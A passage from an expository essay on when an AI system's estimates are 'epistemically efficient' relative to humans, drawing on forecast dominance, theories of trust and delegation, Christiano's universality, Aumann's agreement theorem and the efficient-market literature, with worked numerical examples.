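| The human's signal is the system's, flipped one time in four | 25% | 90% | 0.210 | 0.090 |
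| The human is wrong whenever the system is wrong | 20% | 100% | 0.194 | 0.088 |

The system is efficient only when the human's signal is a garbled copy of its own. Her disagreement then shows only that the coin flipped her signal, so it provides no information about the question. The identity also holds exactly in that row.

The last row shows that a human can be less accurate than the system and still find a predictable error in its estimates. The human in that row is wrong every time she disagrees with the system. Because she knows this, she can raise the system's 90% to 100% whenever she disagrees.

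We can't tell which row we are in from the forecasters' separate records, however much data those contain. DeGroot and Fienberg explain that the separate records are enough to decide whether forecaster A is sufficient for B. To decide whether A is sufficient for the pair, meaning that B's forecast adds nothing once we have A's, we need to know how often it rains for each combination of the two forecasts. They proved that sufficiency for the pair implies sufficiency for B, but not the other way round.

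Krüger and Ziegel give an example of dominance with numerical estimates that is starker than 90/70. In business terms, suppose a company has four branches, whose profits differ from budget by independent amounts that average zero and are equally variable. The system has seen the reports from two branches, and the human has seen the report from a third. Each estimates how far the company's total profit will differ from budget. If we count the variance of one branch as 1, the system's expected squared error is 2 and the human's is 3, and the system dominates her under every rule suited to a mean. But the human has a figure that the system lacks, and if she adds it to the system's estimate, the expected squared error falls to 1.

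When there are only two parties, the data never rule out that a dominant forecaster knows everything we know, which may be part of why it is so natural to think that it must. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022) note in *Information Hierarchies* that if one experiment is better than another in Blackwell's sense, the signals behind them could always be such that whoever sees the better one also sees the worse one. In the 90/70 example, the human's signal could be a garbled copy of the system's, and the system could have seen the copy too. But other explanations also fit the data. Brooks and his coauthors also show that with more than two experiments, it is sometimes impossible for each better-informed person to know everything that the less-informed ones know.

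### What the human knows, and what the system has seen

Criterion (d) covers everything the human knows, which her own estimate may reflect poorly. Suppose a system predicts floods from a river gauge. Its answers are always right on the half of days when the gauge works, and right 80% of the time on the other half, when the gauge is faulty. The system can't detect the faults, so it reports 90% every day, and it is calibrated. A human who has no view about floods says 50% every day. Comparing the two sets of estimates reveals no predictable error, and the identity holds (0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16). But if the human knows that the gauge is faulty today, she can correct the system's 90% to 80%. People's independent estimates won't reveal errors like this, which is another reason to ask them to correct the system's estimates.

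The system doesn't need to know everything the human knows. If it had seen only Ann's coin, it would report a 50% chance that her coin matched Bob's, and Bob, having seen only his own, couldn't improve on that estimate. If the system also told him how Ann's coin had landed, he would know the answer. An estimate can therefore be efficient when we see only the number but not when we also see the reasons behind it.

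Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a stricter standard that the coin system fails. They call a forecaster "cross-ideal" if her forecast is the best that anyone could make from all the forecasters' information pooled together. Making ideal use of your own information doesn't guarantee this. Their example has two forecasters predicting a quantity whose variability changes from case to case. One of them knows the variability in each case and the other knows only how it is distributed. Both make perfect use of what they have, but only the first is cross-ideal. (Such standards are hard to check: in their simulation, a test that sorts questions by both forecasts passed a forecaster who knew the exact chances only 85% of the time, even with a million questions.)

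Efficiency can also disappear when the human learns something new. In the earlier case, where her signal is a garbled copy of the system's, someone reliable might tell her whether her own signal is right today. She would then know the answer, and the system's 90% would be no use to her. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows that for one signal to be more valuable than another whatever else people may be able to consult, every value of the better signal must either reveal the truth or settle what the other signal was. Few real systems could meet that standard.

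### Copies, noise and random numbers

A system can satisfy (d) without contributing anything. Suppose it copies the human's estimate, and this estimate makes full use of what she knows, so that H = E[X | K]. She learns nothing new from the copy, so E[X | A, K] = E[X | K] = H = A. The copier is efficient relative to her, its score equals hers, and the identity holds with a disagreement of zero. A standard of "at least as good as ours" should allow this, but it means efficiency alone is no reason to pay for a system.

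The copier passes (d) only if the human uses what she knows. If the forecaster who always says 80% for a blue sky is standing at a window, a system that copies her fails (d), because she can see the sky and correct the system's estimate.

A good estimate with noise added fails for a different reason. In another of Krüger and Ziegel's examples, the quantity to predict is a known part, which follows a bell curve around zero, plus an unpredictable part. One forecaster reports the known part exactly, and another adds random noise to it. If the noise is as variable as the known part, the best correction to the noisy forecast is to halve it. Someone who has no information about the quantity, but knows how noisy the forecaster is, can make that correction. The noisy forecaster isn't an ideal Bayesian, but (d) still applies to it, because the condition concerns what the human can work out, not how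 the system got its number.

A random number generator outputs only noise, and it fails (d) for the same reason as the system that forecast fair coin tosses by choosing 0% or 100% at random. If it picks a probability between 0% and 100% with each value equally likely, its expected Brier score is 1/3. Always answering 50% would score 1/4, so the generator fails even relative to a person who knows nothing about the question.

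## Judging from our own standpoint: trust, deference and delegation

Real people and AI systems don't start from the same prior, and nobody can write either prior down. We have to use our own expectations to judge whether a system's estimates are at least as good as ours. As before, let A be the system's estimate of a quantity X. Let E now stand for what we expect given everything we know before we see A.

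### Adopting an expert's opinions

Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of trust called reflection in *Belief and the Will* (1984). He applied it to a person's own future opinions: on the supposition that tomorrow she will give rain a 70% chance, she should give it 70% today. Philosophers have since extended the idea to experts of every kind. You reflect an expert if, on learning what all their opinions are, you would adopt them exactly. For a single quantity this means

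E[X | A = a] = a.

This is criterion (d), no predictable error, judged by our own probabilities. Reflecting a system about a quantity means regarding it as epistemically efficient about that quantity.

Reflection fails as a general account of trust when the expert isn't sure that they are the expert. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest. Suppose you decide to defer to the best-informed doctor in a hospital. That doctor is Dr. Lee, but she is only 70% confident that she is the best-informed. When you learn that she is, you become certain of something she isn't certain of, so you can't adopt all her opinions, however good they are.

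One repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak a requirement. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and the expert gives heads a 20% chance if the coin landed heads and an 80% chance if it landed tails. If the expert learned which of these opinions it held, it could work out how the coin had landed, so the repaired principle allows us to defer to it. But if the expert bet for us using its actual opinions, we would lose every time.

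### Total trust

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give a small example of a system that deserves trust although we can't reflect it. The world is in one of two states, a or b, and we give each a 50% chance. The system's probabilities depend on which state is the actual one:

| Actual state | System's probability for a | System's probability for b |
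|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Someone offers a choice between two bets. One pays $1 if the state is a and loses $1 if it is b, and the other does the reverse. To us, each bet is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the state is a, the system estimates the first bet's value at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the second's at −0.6, so it takes the first and wins. If the state is b, it estimates the second bet's value at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it takes that one and wins. We therefore know that the system will earn us $1, even though we don't know which bet it will choose.

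Reflection fails here, because once we hear the system give a an 80% chance, we know that the state is a. But we do follow the system in a weaker sense: when it thinks a is likely, so do we. Dorst and colleagues call the general form of this total trust. We totally trust a system if

E[X | A ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. If we learn that the system expects at least 10 inches of rain, then we also expect at least 10. Because X can be any quantity, including minus the rainfall, the condition also works downwards: if the system expects at most 10 inches, so do we. (A logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, trusts its later self in much this way.)

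### Handing over every decision

Dorst and colleagues' main theorem is that we totally trust a system exactly when, for every decision we could face, we expect to do at least as well by letting it choose for us as by choosing for ourselves. This assumes that the system shares our goals.

With two options, total trust in the system is enough to justify letting it choose. Let X and Y be what the options would earn us. The system picks X when it expects X − Y to be at least zero. If we totally trust it, then on learning this we also expect X − Y to be at least zero. So we expect X to be at least as good as Y on average when the system picks X, and Y to be at least as good as X when it picks Y. We therefore expect letting the system choose to be at least as good as always taking X or always taking Y. The proof for more options is longer.

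Trust is also necessary. Suppose that when the system expects an investment to pay $100 or more, we expect it to pay only $80, and that the system's estimate is otherwise below $90. If we let the system choose between the investment and a sure $90, it will choose the investment exactly when we think the investment is worth $80, so we would do better to take the $90 every time.

The theorem needs total trust to cover every quantity, not just the system's probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer, retold here as an election. One of three parties will win, and someone offers us an investment that gains $29 if party 1 wins, loses $3 if party 2 wins and loses $13 if party 3 wins.

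| Party that will in fact win | Our probability | System's probabilities for 1, 2 and 3 | System's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45%, 10%, 45% | $6.90 |
| 2 | 56% | 15%, 70%, 15% | $0.30 |
| 3 | 27% | 30%, 10%, 60% | $0.60 |

Here we trust the system about every yes-or-no question, such as whether party 1 will win. If we learn that it gives party 1 at least 30%, our own probability rises to about 39%. But the system will buy the investment whoever is going to win, and even before it tells us anything, we expect the investment to lose 26 cents. A good record on yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't justify letting a system make decisions that depend on several outcomes at once.

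### Expecting the system to be more accurate

Someone who cares about accuracy can also reach total trust without having a decision to make. Dorst and colleagues prove that we totally trust a system about a given quantity exactly when we expect its estimate to be at least as accurate as our own under every proper scoring rule. These rules usually grade probabilities, but Campbell-Moore's *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) works out what they look like for estimates of other quantities. Molinari proved the equivalence for all quantities together, using rules that penalize a forecaster for accepting gambles that lose money and for refusing ones that would have made money.

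Even if we expect a system to score better than we do under one scoring rule, relying on its estimates can lead us to make worse decisions. The following example is adapted from Dorst and colleagues. On half of all days, a system gives a 90% chance of rain, and it rains on 80% of those days. On the other half, the system gives a 40% chance, and it never rains. Knowing only that it rains on 40% of days, we would estimate 40% every day. The system's expected Brier score is 0.165 and ours is 0.24, so by that rule we should prefer the system's estimates. But suppose a bet costs 85 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Using our own estimate, we would refuse it. Using the system's, we would accept it whenever the estimate was 90%, and lose 5 cents on average each time.

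Total trust is thus a form of forecast dominance that we judge after seeing our own evidence, which makes it stricter than dominance over a long run of questions. In the earlier example, the system's signal is right 90% of the time and the human's independent signal is right 70% of the time, so the system dominates her. If her signal today favors "yes", she gives it 70%. If the system then gives "yes" only 10%, she will put the chance at about 21%, but total trust would require 10% or less.

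So she shouldn't leave every bet to the system. Suppose a bet costs 15 cents and pays a dollar if the answer is "yes". Taking it is worth 55 cents to her, while letting the system decide is worth about 53, because the system will turn the bet down in some cases where she would still want it. If she had to choose before seeing her signal, she would do better to delegate, which would be worth 37.5 cents, than to take the bet, which would be worth 35.

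### Delegating to a system that is predictably wrong

Total trust is also weaker than efficiency, and Herrmann and colleagues use a bet on rain to show how much weaker. We give rain a 50% chance, and the system will say either 60% or 40%. We think it is badly underconfident, so if it says 60%, we'll be certain of rain, and if it says 40%, we'll be certain of no rain. Someone will offer us a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, but we don't yet know the price. Should we let the system decide whether to buy?

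| Price of ticket | Expected profit if we decide alone | If the system decides | If we hear the system's estimate, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents | 35 cents |
| 50 cents | 0 | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 90 cents | 0 | 0 | 5 cents |

If we must either decide alone or delegate the decision to the system, we should delegate, because the system does at least as well at every price and much better at prices near 50 cents. Yet we know that the system's estimate of 60% is 40 points too low. At a price of 90 cents, it will refuse a ticket that we would know was certain to win if we had heard its estimate.

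*Local Trust*, a post based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives a less extreme case. Alice forecasts rain at 100%, 75%, 25% or 0%. When she says 75%, it rains 70% of the time, and her other forecasts are calibrated. She says 100% on one day in 15 and 75% on one day in three. We can trust her about rain, because on the days when she says 75% or more, it rains 75% of the time. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 72 cents. If we know only that it rains on 40% of days, we would refuse the ticket and earn nothing. If Alice decides for us, she buys it whenever she says 75% or 100%, and earns us an average of 1.2 cents a day. If we hear her forecast and decide ourselves, we buy only when she says 100%, and earn an average of almost 1.9 cents a day.

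In both cases, we compare the system's estimate with the one we held before hearing it. Efficiency compares the system's estimate with the best one we could form after hearing it. Total trust is the relevant standard when we hand over a decision that we won't see again, such as a trade that a program must make in a millisecond. If the system will report to us and we will decide, efficiency matters because we need to know whether we can stop looking for corrections.

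The two standards differ in these examples because we trust the forecaster only about rain. Suppose we also had to delegate a bet on rain at 90 cents that is cancelled unless the system's forecast is 60%. We would accept this bet because we cannot lose it. The system would refuse it, so we no longer want it to make all our decisions. Dorst and colleagues point out that if an expert is sure that it is the expert, trusting it on every question, including questions about its own opinions, amounts to reflection.

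### When the system wants something else

So far we have assumed that the system would choose what we would want if we had its beliefs. Suppose instead that a financial adviser estimates investment returns perfectly but earns a commission on only one of two funds. We could trust her estimates completely and still lose money by letting her choose the fund.

Herrmann and colleagues prove a general result about delegation to agents who know their own beliefs and goals and who could face a rich enough range of choices. We should leave all those choices to such an agent only if it shares every preference between acts that we would have after learning its beliefs and goals. Also, if it thinks one event is more likely than another, we must come to think the first is at least as likely as the second. They describe this as near-perfect alignment. Trusting the system's estimates is therefore no longer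 enough to guarantee that we should delegate to it.

Delegation for a limited purpose requires much less. People hire advisers when the advice is worth more than the fee, and an agent may be worth hiring even when its estimates are no better than ours. Herrmann and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and goals. Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. Alice would earn an average of $0.67 a box by herself and $1.90 through Bob, so she would gain by delegating even if he kept a dollar from each box. Profiting from delegation to an AI is therefore weak evidence that its estimates are efficient, because the profit may come from actions that are available to it but not to us.

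### Trust that survives a second opinion

Total trust leaves out what other people believe. We might trust a system until we learned that an experienced doctor disagreed with it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano defines a condition that covers this case. Let 𝔼¹ be the system's expectations, 𝔼² someone else's, and 𝔼 those of the person making the comparison. Then 𝔼¹ epistemically dominates 𝔼², from the standpoint of 𝔼, if

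𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable condition Φ. Φ is a piece of information about what the two parties believe, such as "the system gives this tumor about a 60% chance of being malignant and the doctor gives it about 20%". The formula requires that whatever we learn of this kind, we expect the truth to equal the system's estimate on average. In this example, we would put the chance at about 60% and give the doctor's 20% no further weight.

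Because this condition is an equality, it is closer to reflection than to total trust, and the underconfident rain forecaster fails it. The system in the 90/70 example also fails it, because learning that the human disagrees with the system would lower our estimate.

Christiano allows only conditions that are simple to define and can be confirmed from a finite number of approximate facts about the two sets of beliefs. He thinks some such restriction is needed, at minimum, to avoid paradoxes about quantities that depend on the system's own beliefs. For example, the claim "the system gives this claim a probability below 50%" is true if the system gives it 40% and false if the system gives it 60%. Anyone who sees the exact probability can predict the error, however clever the system is. Christiano isn't certain that his definition handles such cases correctly.

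Christiano wants the system to dominate computations as well as people, including computations such as the process that trains a neural network, so he has to say what a computation believes. For a question-answering system, he takes its answers as its beliefs. For anything else, he suggests several methods. If a chess program gives up a pawn to gain time, we can assume that it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. We can also check how a program's output depends on the facts. If it prints 1 for a certain number and would have printed 0 had that number not been prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. Christiano calls attributing beliefs the most informal step in his proposal. His rule of thumb is that the method of reading off beliefs shouldn't itself do the difficult reasoning, and he requires the system to do better than the beliefs found by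 any reasonable method.

For people, this requirement covers what they do as well as what they say. A gardener might say she has no idea whether there will be frost and still cover her tomatoes on exactly the right nights.

Christiano admits that the verdict depends heavily on who is judging. A system that dominates everything from our standpoint must know every fact that we know. (It may not need all of them for a single question. For example, neither Ann nor Bob could improve on the system's 50% chance that their coins matched. But his definition covers every quantity, including how Bob's coin landed.) In his example, Google engineers conclude that their AI serves its users well, but a user with different beliefs disagrees. He hoped that someone would find a definition without this dependence, perhaps by saying what makes a belief justified, but he saw no immediate way to do it.

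He argues that a verdict from our own standpoint is still useful. If the system dominates some other program and that program plans to trick it, we don't expect the trick to work, so we have one less reason to worry. This seems right, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the person judging. For example, a person who believes in astrology might judge that an astrologer's estimates dominate everyone else's.

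### What a shared prior rules out

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two ideal Bayesians share a prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The proof starts from all the situations that are consistent with what is common knowledge. Ann gives the same probability in every one of them, say 70%, so the event happens in 70% of them, weighted by the shared prior. If Bob gave 50% in every one of them, the event would have to happen in 50% of them under the same weighting, which contradicts the 70%.

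In the 90/70 example, suppose the system reports 90% and the human's signal points the other way. After hearing the system's estimate, she announces that she puts the chance at 79%. The system can infer her signal from this, and it moves to 79% too.

Robin Hanson's *Disagreement Is Unpredictable* (2002) extends this to estimates that people haven't made yet. If people share a common prior, none of them can publicly predict whether another person's later estimate will be higher or lower than their own current one. When the system announces 90%, its information implies a 66% chance that the human's next estimate will be about 95.5% and a 34% chance that it will be about 79.4%. Weighted by these chances, her estimate averages 90%, the same as the system's. If the average were lower, the system would already have had a reason to lower its own estimate.

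Differing priors make all of this possible. Suppose a human estimates that one in five drugs of a certain type work, and a system estimates that half of them do. Both then see the same trial, whose result is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, and both update correctly by the rules of probability. The human's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%, and the system's go from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. They could keep discussing the drug without either estimate changing. From the human's standpoint, the system's estimate is 30 points too high, while from the system's standpoint, its own estimate has no predictable error and the human's is 30 points too low.

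So if we can predict that an AI will be more optimistic than we are about a certain type of drug, and it still is after both sides have heard each other out, one of the assumptions must be false. Perhaps the priors differ, or somebody reasoned badly or wasn't honest. We can't tell from the disagreement who is wrong, but we could find out by checking how many drugs of this type have worked in the past.

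### Replacing our reasons or adding to them

We can either replace our own reasons with an AI's estimate or weigh the estimate along with them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the first policy AI preemptionism and argues for the second.

The case for preemption rests on track records. If an authority is reliably better than you, mixing in your own views risks making the result worse. In the 90/70 example, a simple average of the two estimates did worse than the system alone, but combining the two signals correctly did better. So the track-record argument supports discarding your own evidence only if you would weigh it badly.

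Lange argues that AI makes the known problems with preemption worse. An authority may not have considered everything that a layperson knows. With an opaque system that is usually right, users may wrongly assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis also has nothing left to check it with. Lange therefore treats an AI's output as one reason among others, though often a strong one. He would have users defer to a reliable system by default, but hold back or reconsider if

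- the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

He adds that this keeps experts in practice, so that they are still able to notice when a system goes wrong.

If a system is efficient relative to us, the two policies give the same answer, because weighing everything we know brings us back to the system's estimate. Lange's policy is safer when we aren't sure the system is efficient, but his last condition is hard to apply. The human whose signal is a garbled copy of the system's may feel that her reasons are independent, although the system has already used them. If she weighs them as if they were independent, her confidence in the system's answer will drop from 90% to 79%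 whenever she disagrees with it and rise to 95.5% whenever she agrees. Her Brier score will then be 0.095, worse than the 0.090 she would get by copying the system's estimate.

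## What efficient markets lend to the idea, and where the comparison fails

Many sensible people trust the price of a heavily traded share over their own reasoning. The usual justification is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that such prices reflect the available information. Arbital treats this hypothesis as the main precedent for epistemic efficiency, but economists have stated it in several ways, and epistemic efficiency is modeled on only some of them.

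### Unpredictable changes, information and profits

In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965), Paul Samuelson showed why the changes in a good price should be impossible to predict. His argument is easiest to see with futures contracts, which fix today the price of goods to be delivered later. Let S be the market price on the delivery date, and let Φₜ be everything traders know at time t. If the futures price is always the expected value of S, then Fₜ = E[S | Φₜ]. As long as traders forget nothing, the law of iterated expectations gives

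E[Fₜ₊₁ | Φₜ] = E[ E[S | Φₜ₊₁] | Φₜ ] = E[S | Φₜ] = Fₜ.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value is its present value. Suppose wheat will sell for $6 a bushel after a dry summer and $4 after a wet one, and the two are equally likely. The futures price is $5. After tomorrow's weather report, the chance of a dry summer will be either 70% or 30%, so the price will move to $5.40 or $4.60. Traders know that the price will change tomorrow but cannot predict the direction.

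The same holds for a system that revises its forecasts. If it gives a candidate a 60% chance today and we expect it to give 65% next week, we can tell before the election that at least one of those estimates isn't efficient relative to us.

Whether a change is predictable depends on what the person predicting it knows. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if prices "fully reflect" available information, and then pointed out that this phrase is too general to test. His testable version compares the next price with the price that a model of expected returns would project from the information Φ. The difference should average zero given Φ. He sorted the research by what Φ contained: past prices only, everything public, or also the private knowledge of particular investors. In 1970 he found no important evidence against efficiency for past prices or public news,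 and limited evidence against it for private knowledge. (Computing power matters as well as information. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, note that a market can be efficient for a day-trader but not for a hedge fund with more of it.)

Michael Jensen's *Some Anomalous Evidence Regarding Market Efficiency* (1978) defines a market as efficient with respect to some information if nobody can make an economic profit by trading on it. An economic profit is one that remains after allowing for risk and costs.

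Epistemic efficiency takes from Samuelson the condition that expected error is zero, but measures error against the truth instead of the next price. Like Fama's version of market efficiency, it is relative to a body of information, which here is whatever the humans used as the benchmark know. Unlike Jensen's version, it makes no allowance for costs, so anyone who wants one has to add a tolerance.

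It also leaves out a stricter condition. Lecture slides by Franzoni (2026) quote Burton Malkiel's 1992 definition, which requires that prices wouldn't move if someone revealed the information to every trader. In the earlier example, the system has seen Ann's coin and gives a 50% chance that it matches Bob's. If Bob told the system how his coin had landed, its estimate would jump to 0% or 100%. The system fails Malkiel's condition, but it is still efficient relative to Bob, because he couldn't have predicted the direction of the jump.

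### How a profit corrects a price

Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if a bill becomes law is trading at 60 cents. A trader reads the committee's minutes and concludes that the chance is 70%. Each ticket at 60 cents has an expected profit of 10 cents, so she buys. Once the owners willing to sell at 60 cents have sold, the next ones want 62, then 65. She and any rivals who have read the minutes keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents, when another ticket would earn them nothing on average. Someone who reads the minutes the next morning will find the price already reflects them.

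The rivals matter because a lone buyer might stop early to avoid driving up her own costs. It also matters that using the information changes the estimate. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, observe that patterns in prices tend to disappear once many investors discover them. By contrast, if an AI model's estimates of cattle weight are 2% high and nobody retrains it, a farmer can correct for the error for years and the estimates will still be 2% high.

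Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, uses this mechanism to explain where to expect uncorrected mistakes. He thought Japan's central bank was creating far too little money. Investors who agreed had already allowed for the bad policy in share prices, so they couldn't profit from knowing about it, and their trades didn't change the policy. Only the bank could, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Errors that nobody can bet on are also harder to prove. A reader of the book doubted that the bank's mistake was so clear, noting that Japan's output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, against 2.0% in the United States.

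### What corrects a system that nobody trades against

A person who sees an error in a lone system's estimates can't profit by correcting it, just as with the central bank's policy. Arbital's answer, as with the hydrogen atoms, is that the system corrects itself. To do so, the system must have information at least as good as ours, actually go through the reasoning we would use, and report the result.

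A commenter on Arbital tried to prove that a superintelligence would be epistemically efficient relative to humans. He assumed that it wouldn't knowingly keep a bias and that it would be better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. He concluded that if humans could predict an error, the system could too, and would remove it. But a system can be better at predicting its errors overall and still miss some that humans catch. In the 90/70 example, the system is the better forecaster by every proper scoring rule, and the human can still correct it.

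Training could do part of the traders' work. If developers grade a system's answers with a proper scoring rule and adjust it to improve its score, then any predictable error costs it points, and training will tend to remove the error. This reaches only errors that show up on graded questions and that the training method is able to fix. (A logical inductor uses simulated traders instead.)

The market analogy gives good reason to expect efficiency where many questions of the same kind have been graded, such as forecasts of tomorrow's weather, but much less reason to expect it on questions nobody has graded.

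### Hard to exploit but far from the truth

If Anyone Builds It suggests that "inexploitable prices hypothesis" would have been a better name than "efficient markets hypothesis", since the hypothesis claims only that certain markets are hard to exploit. A price can be hard to exploit even when it is badly wrong.

Fama's 1991 sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, describes a model of this kind by Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers. Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $130, and the gap closes by a thousandth on an average day. The expected fall tomorrow is 3 cents, which is too small to notice among random daily moves of a dollar or more. The gap takes almost 700 trading days to halve. A person who knew the true value could predict that the price overestimates it by $30, but could say almost nothing useful about tomorrow's price change.

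Defenders of market efficiency replied that such swings should show up over longer periods, because a price that has risen too far must eventually fall. Fama and Kenneth French looked for these reversals in American share returns from 1926 to 1985. They found them over three to five years, but not when they left out the years before 1941. Sixty years contain only twelve separate five-year periods, too few to settle the matter.

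The problem is worse for shares than for most estimates because we never learn a share's true value, only its later prices. We can directly check estimates of quantities like next month's rainfall for predictable errors, because we can later measure them.

### Prices include a payment for risk

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if there is a recession next year. Everyone agrees that the chance is 20%, but an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to people in a recession as in good times. If we count a dollar in good times as 1, a guaranteed dollar next year is worth 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, and the ticket is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. If we ignore interest, the ticket's price is therefore 0.3/1.1, or about 27 cents.

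The price is 7 points above the probability even though nobody has made a mistake, because buyers pay extra for money that arrives when they need it most, as they do with fire insurance. Most shares instead do badly in recessions, when people need money, so people will hold them only at prices low enough to give a good return on average. Today's share price is therefore usually too low, predictably, as a forecast of next year's price.

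Suppose we collected many such tickets and found that recessions followed only 20% of the time at a price of 27 cents. The market might be inefficient, or it might be efficient, with a price that includes a premium for risk. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem, because we can test whether prices reflect information "properly" only together with a model that defines "properly". He considers it a more serious obstacle than trading costs.

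Fama's reply to critics relies largely on event studies, which measure how quickly prices react to news such as a takeover bid. These studies come closest to separating the two explanations, because any reasonable payment for risk over a few days is tiny, and he judged their evidence mostly favorable to efficiency. He was more cautious about longer periods, over which returns turned out to be partly predictable. He leaned toward explaining this by changing payments for risk, since the predictable part was common to shares and bonds and followed business conditions, but he accepted that the tests might never establish that explanation.

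Epistemic efficiency mostly escapes this problem, because we ask the system for a probability and don't pay it to bear risk. Its answers could still be skewed for other reasons, as a weather service might overstate the chance of rain because people complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine. But if we can predict the error, the estimates aren't efficient relative to us, whatever caused it. We need to know the cause only if we want to fix the system.

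### Trading costs and the price of information

Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens is worth 61 cents and trades at 60, with a 2-cent fee to buy it. Nobody can profit by correcting the price, so the market is efficient by Jensen's definition. But someone who only wants to know the probability can correct 60% to 61% without paying the fee, so the price isn't epistemically efficient relative to her.

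Real markets contain errors of roughly this sort. Fama reports work by Jennifer Conrad and Gautam Kaul, who measured how strongly one week's share returns predicted the next week's. The correlation was 0.09 for the largest tenth of companies on the New York exchange, which means that one week's returns explained less than 1% of the variation in the next week's. It was about 0.3 for portfolios that included the smallest companies, although some of that came from out-of-date prices. Defenders of market efficiency can fairly reply that errors this small hardly affect anyone's decisions. Fama also points out that high trading costs reduce the number of trades but don't imply that the prices are wrong when trades happen.

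Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) raise a deeper objection in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, which is that prices can't keep revealing all information if it costs money to gather. If they did, people who had paid for information would earn no more than people who hadn't, so everyone would stop paying. Prices would then contain no information, and gathering it would become profitable again.

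In their model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. A share's return has a part that traders can learn by paying a cost c and a part that nobody can learn. The supply of shares also varies at random, so people who see only the price can't tell whether it is high because informed traders expect a good return or because few shares are for sale. Traders keep paying for information until it is no longer worth the cost. When some traders have paid and others haven't, the variance of the return for someone who sees only the price is e^(2ac) times the variance for someone who has paid, where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, the uninformed face about 10% more variance, and the gap almost disappears when information is almost free.

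Fama accepts that the extreme version of market efficiency is false for this reason, but keeps it as a simple benchmark. For a realistic version, he uses Jensen's idea that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. A heavily traded market can then leave its professionals enough profit for a normal living, and very little for anybody else.

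This argument doesn't rule out an efficient AI system, because the system's owner can pay for research without needing to profit from its mistakes. But the argument does apply to the people who check the system. If everyone believes the system's estimates can't be improved, nobody has a reason to spend money looking for errors, and nobody will notice if the belief stops being true.

### When a price is a probability

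Prediction markets sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006), Charles Manski argued that a price of 60 cents doesn't necessarily mean the event has a 60% chance. He considered traders who care only about expected profit, have equal budgets and bet as much as they are allowed to.

At a price of π, a dollar buys 1/π "yes" tickets or 1/(1 − π) "no" tickets, and each "yes" ticket must be matched by a "no" ticket. The numbers match only if a share π of the traders buy "yes". So a price of 60 cents shows that 60% of traders think the chance is above 60%, but not how far above. The average estimate could be about 37%, if those traders all think the chance is 61% and the rest think it is zero, or about 84%, if those traders are certain of "yes" and the rest think the chance is 59%.

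Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that real traders rarely bet everything. If traders value money logarithmically, so that doubling their wealth is always worth the same to them, a trader with wealth w who believes the chance is p will buy w(p − π)/(π(1 − π)) tickets at price π, or sell if that number is negative. Purchases and sales balance only when π equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With equal wealth, the traders at 61% and at zero would produce a price of about 37 cents instead of 60. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price is usually close to the average belief under many other assumptions too, though it is sometimes biased.

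Their answer seems right but incomplete, because an average belief can itself be predictably wrong, as the simple average was in the 90/70 example. We can read a price as a good probability if the event has little effect on how much traders need money, traders bet moderately, and people who weigh the evidence well hold most of the money.

### Betting at the system's own odds

We can keep the useful part of the comparison without a market. Suppose the system states a probability q, then sells "yes" tickets at q dollars each and "no" tickets at 1 − q to people who have seen q. There are no fees, and buying doesn't move the price. As before, we leave out questions on which a bettor holds private facts. These people can find a bet with an expected profit exactly when they can predict an error in q, so they can find none if the system is efficient relative to them.

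John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out how fast such a bettor's money can grow in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Suppose the bettor correctly puts the chance at p, and she divides all her money between the two kinds of ticket, with a share b on "yes". Her money is multiplied by b/q if the answer is yes and by (1 − b)/(1 − q) if it is no. The expected logarithm of that multiplier is

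p ln(b/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − b)/(1 − q)).

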